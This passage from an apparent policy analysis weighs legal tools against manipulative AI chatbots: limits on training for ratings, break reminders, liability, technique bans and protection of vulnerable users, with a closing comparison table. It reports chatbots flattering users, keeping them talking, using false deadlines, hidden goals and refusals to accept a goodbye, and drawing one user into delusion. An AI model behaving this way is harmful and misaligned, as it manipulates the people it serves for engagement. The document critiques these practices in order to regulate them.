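Limits on training could address one source of flattery, the ratings that reward agreement. But training on ratings also makes models clearer and more useful, and some groups of raters do not reward flattery, so a ban on using ratings would sacrifice too much. A more modest rule could require companies that use raw user ratings as a reward to measure sycophancy as well. Georgetown Law recommends separating safety decisions from efforts to increase revenue, which is sensible but hard for an outsider to verify.

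Limits on how long people talk are easier to check but less precise. JCOTS recommends a break reminder every two hours for all users. Ambrose opposes mandatory reminders and time caps, and notes that children can get around a cap by opening another account. The participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became attached to a warm model by talking to it for five to ten minutes a day, so they would never have seen a two-hour reminder. Reminders might interrupt a long delusional conversation, but nobody has tested this.

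Forbidding companies to reward a model for prolonging conversations would make more sense. Even this rule has a drawback, since a good tutor also keeps students talking. Kirk and colleagues note that attachment that grows while excitement fades is not necessarily worrying, because the same happens in healthy human relationships. They worried about attachment that grew without benefiting the person, and minutes of use cannot measure that.

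### Liability

Liability can cover harm from any of the mechanisms, but only after someone has been hurt and can prove what caused it. It may still change what companies do beforehand. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors in 2025 after families sued, though regulators and the press were also pressuring it. Lawsuits also reveal evidence. JCOTS says much of what is known about how social media platforms perform on safety came from whistleblowers, journalists and court cases.

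Weiner (2026), in *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, argues that large civil penalties for injuring children, together with data privacy law, would change companies' business models. But companies facing large, unpredictable claims may stop their chatbots from discussing difficult subjects at all. Legislators could reduce this risk by tying penalties to specific failures, such as releasing a model without the required tests. Penalties also have little effect on companies that cannot pay them.

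### Forbidding the process or the harm

A law that applies only after harm is proven, or that sets a high threshold for harm, as Article 5 does, will miss many small wrongs and address large ones late. But banning every manipulative process could prohibit ordinary kindness. It is better to regulate each technique according to whether it has honest uses and how easily a regulator can recognise it.

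False deadlines, secret sponsorship and refusals to accept a goodbye do users little good, and a regulator can find them in a transcript or in the chatbot's instructions. The law can forbid them outright, because they wrong people even when they cause no loss. Warmth and agreement are often good for people, so the law should penalise them only with evidence of harm or of a company's failure to test for it. This would leave some harmful flattery unpunished, but it would also allow a chatbot to comfort someone after a funeral.

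### Protecting everyone or only the vulnerable

Many laws give extra protection to minors, and some to people with disabilities. These groups are easy to define in a statute, but people can also become vulnerable during a conversation. JCOTS cites a six-month study in which practical conversations often became intimate, a change the researchers called "relational drift". Allan Brooks had no psychiatric diagnosis when he asked ChatGPT about pi, and a screening form would not have identified him as vulnerable that day.

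The basic protections, above all safe defaults, an easy exit and testing before release, should therefore cover everyone. None of these requires a company to know who the user is. Further protection could depend on what happens in the conversation. If a user starts to describe a secret mission, the chatbot could stop endorsing it and suggest that the user talk to someone they trust, without the company storing a diagnosis or alerting anyone. The chatbot would sometimes mistake a novelist's fiction for a real belief, which would annoy the novelist but not harm them. Stricter defaults are justified for children, since the law already treats them differently, but this doesn't justify identity checks for every adult.

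In the table, "tested" means an experiment found a benefit, "likely" means there is good reason to expect one, and "partly" means the instrument covers only some cases. "No" means tests found no clear benefit or the instrument does not address the mechanism.

| Instrument | Flattery | Repeated agreement | Confident error | Hidden goal | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | No | No | No | No | No |
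| Disclosure of goals and tactics | No | No | No | Tested | Unknown |
| Warning about flattery | No | Unknown | No | No | Unknown |
| Accuracy rules | No | Partly | Likely | Partly | No |
| Bans on named techniques | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Age limits | Minors only | Minors only | Minors only | Minors only | Minors only |
| Crisis protocols | No | Limit the damage | No | No | Limit the damage |
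| Testing before release | Likely | Likely | Likely | Partly | Unknown |
| Limits on training for approval or time spent | Likely | Likely | No | No | Likely |
| Liability | After harm | After harm | After harm | After harm | After harm |
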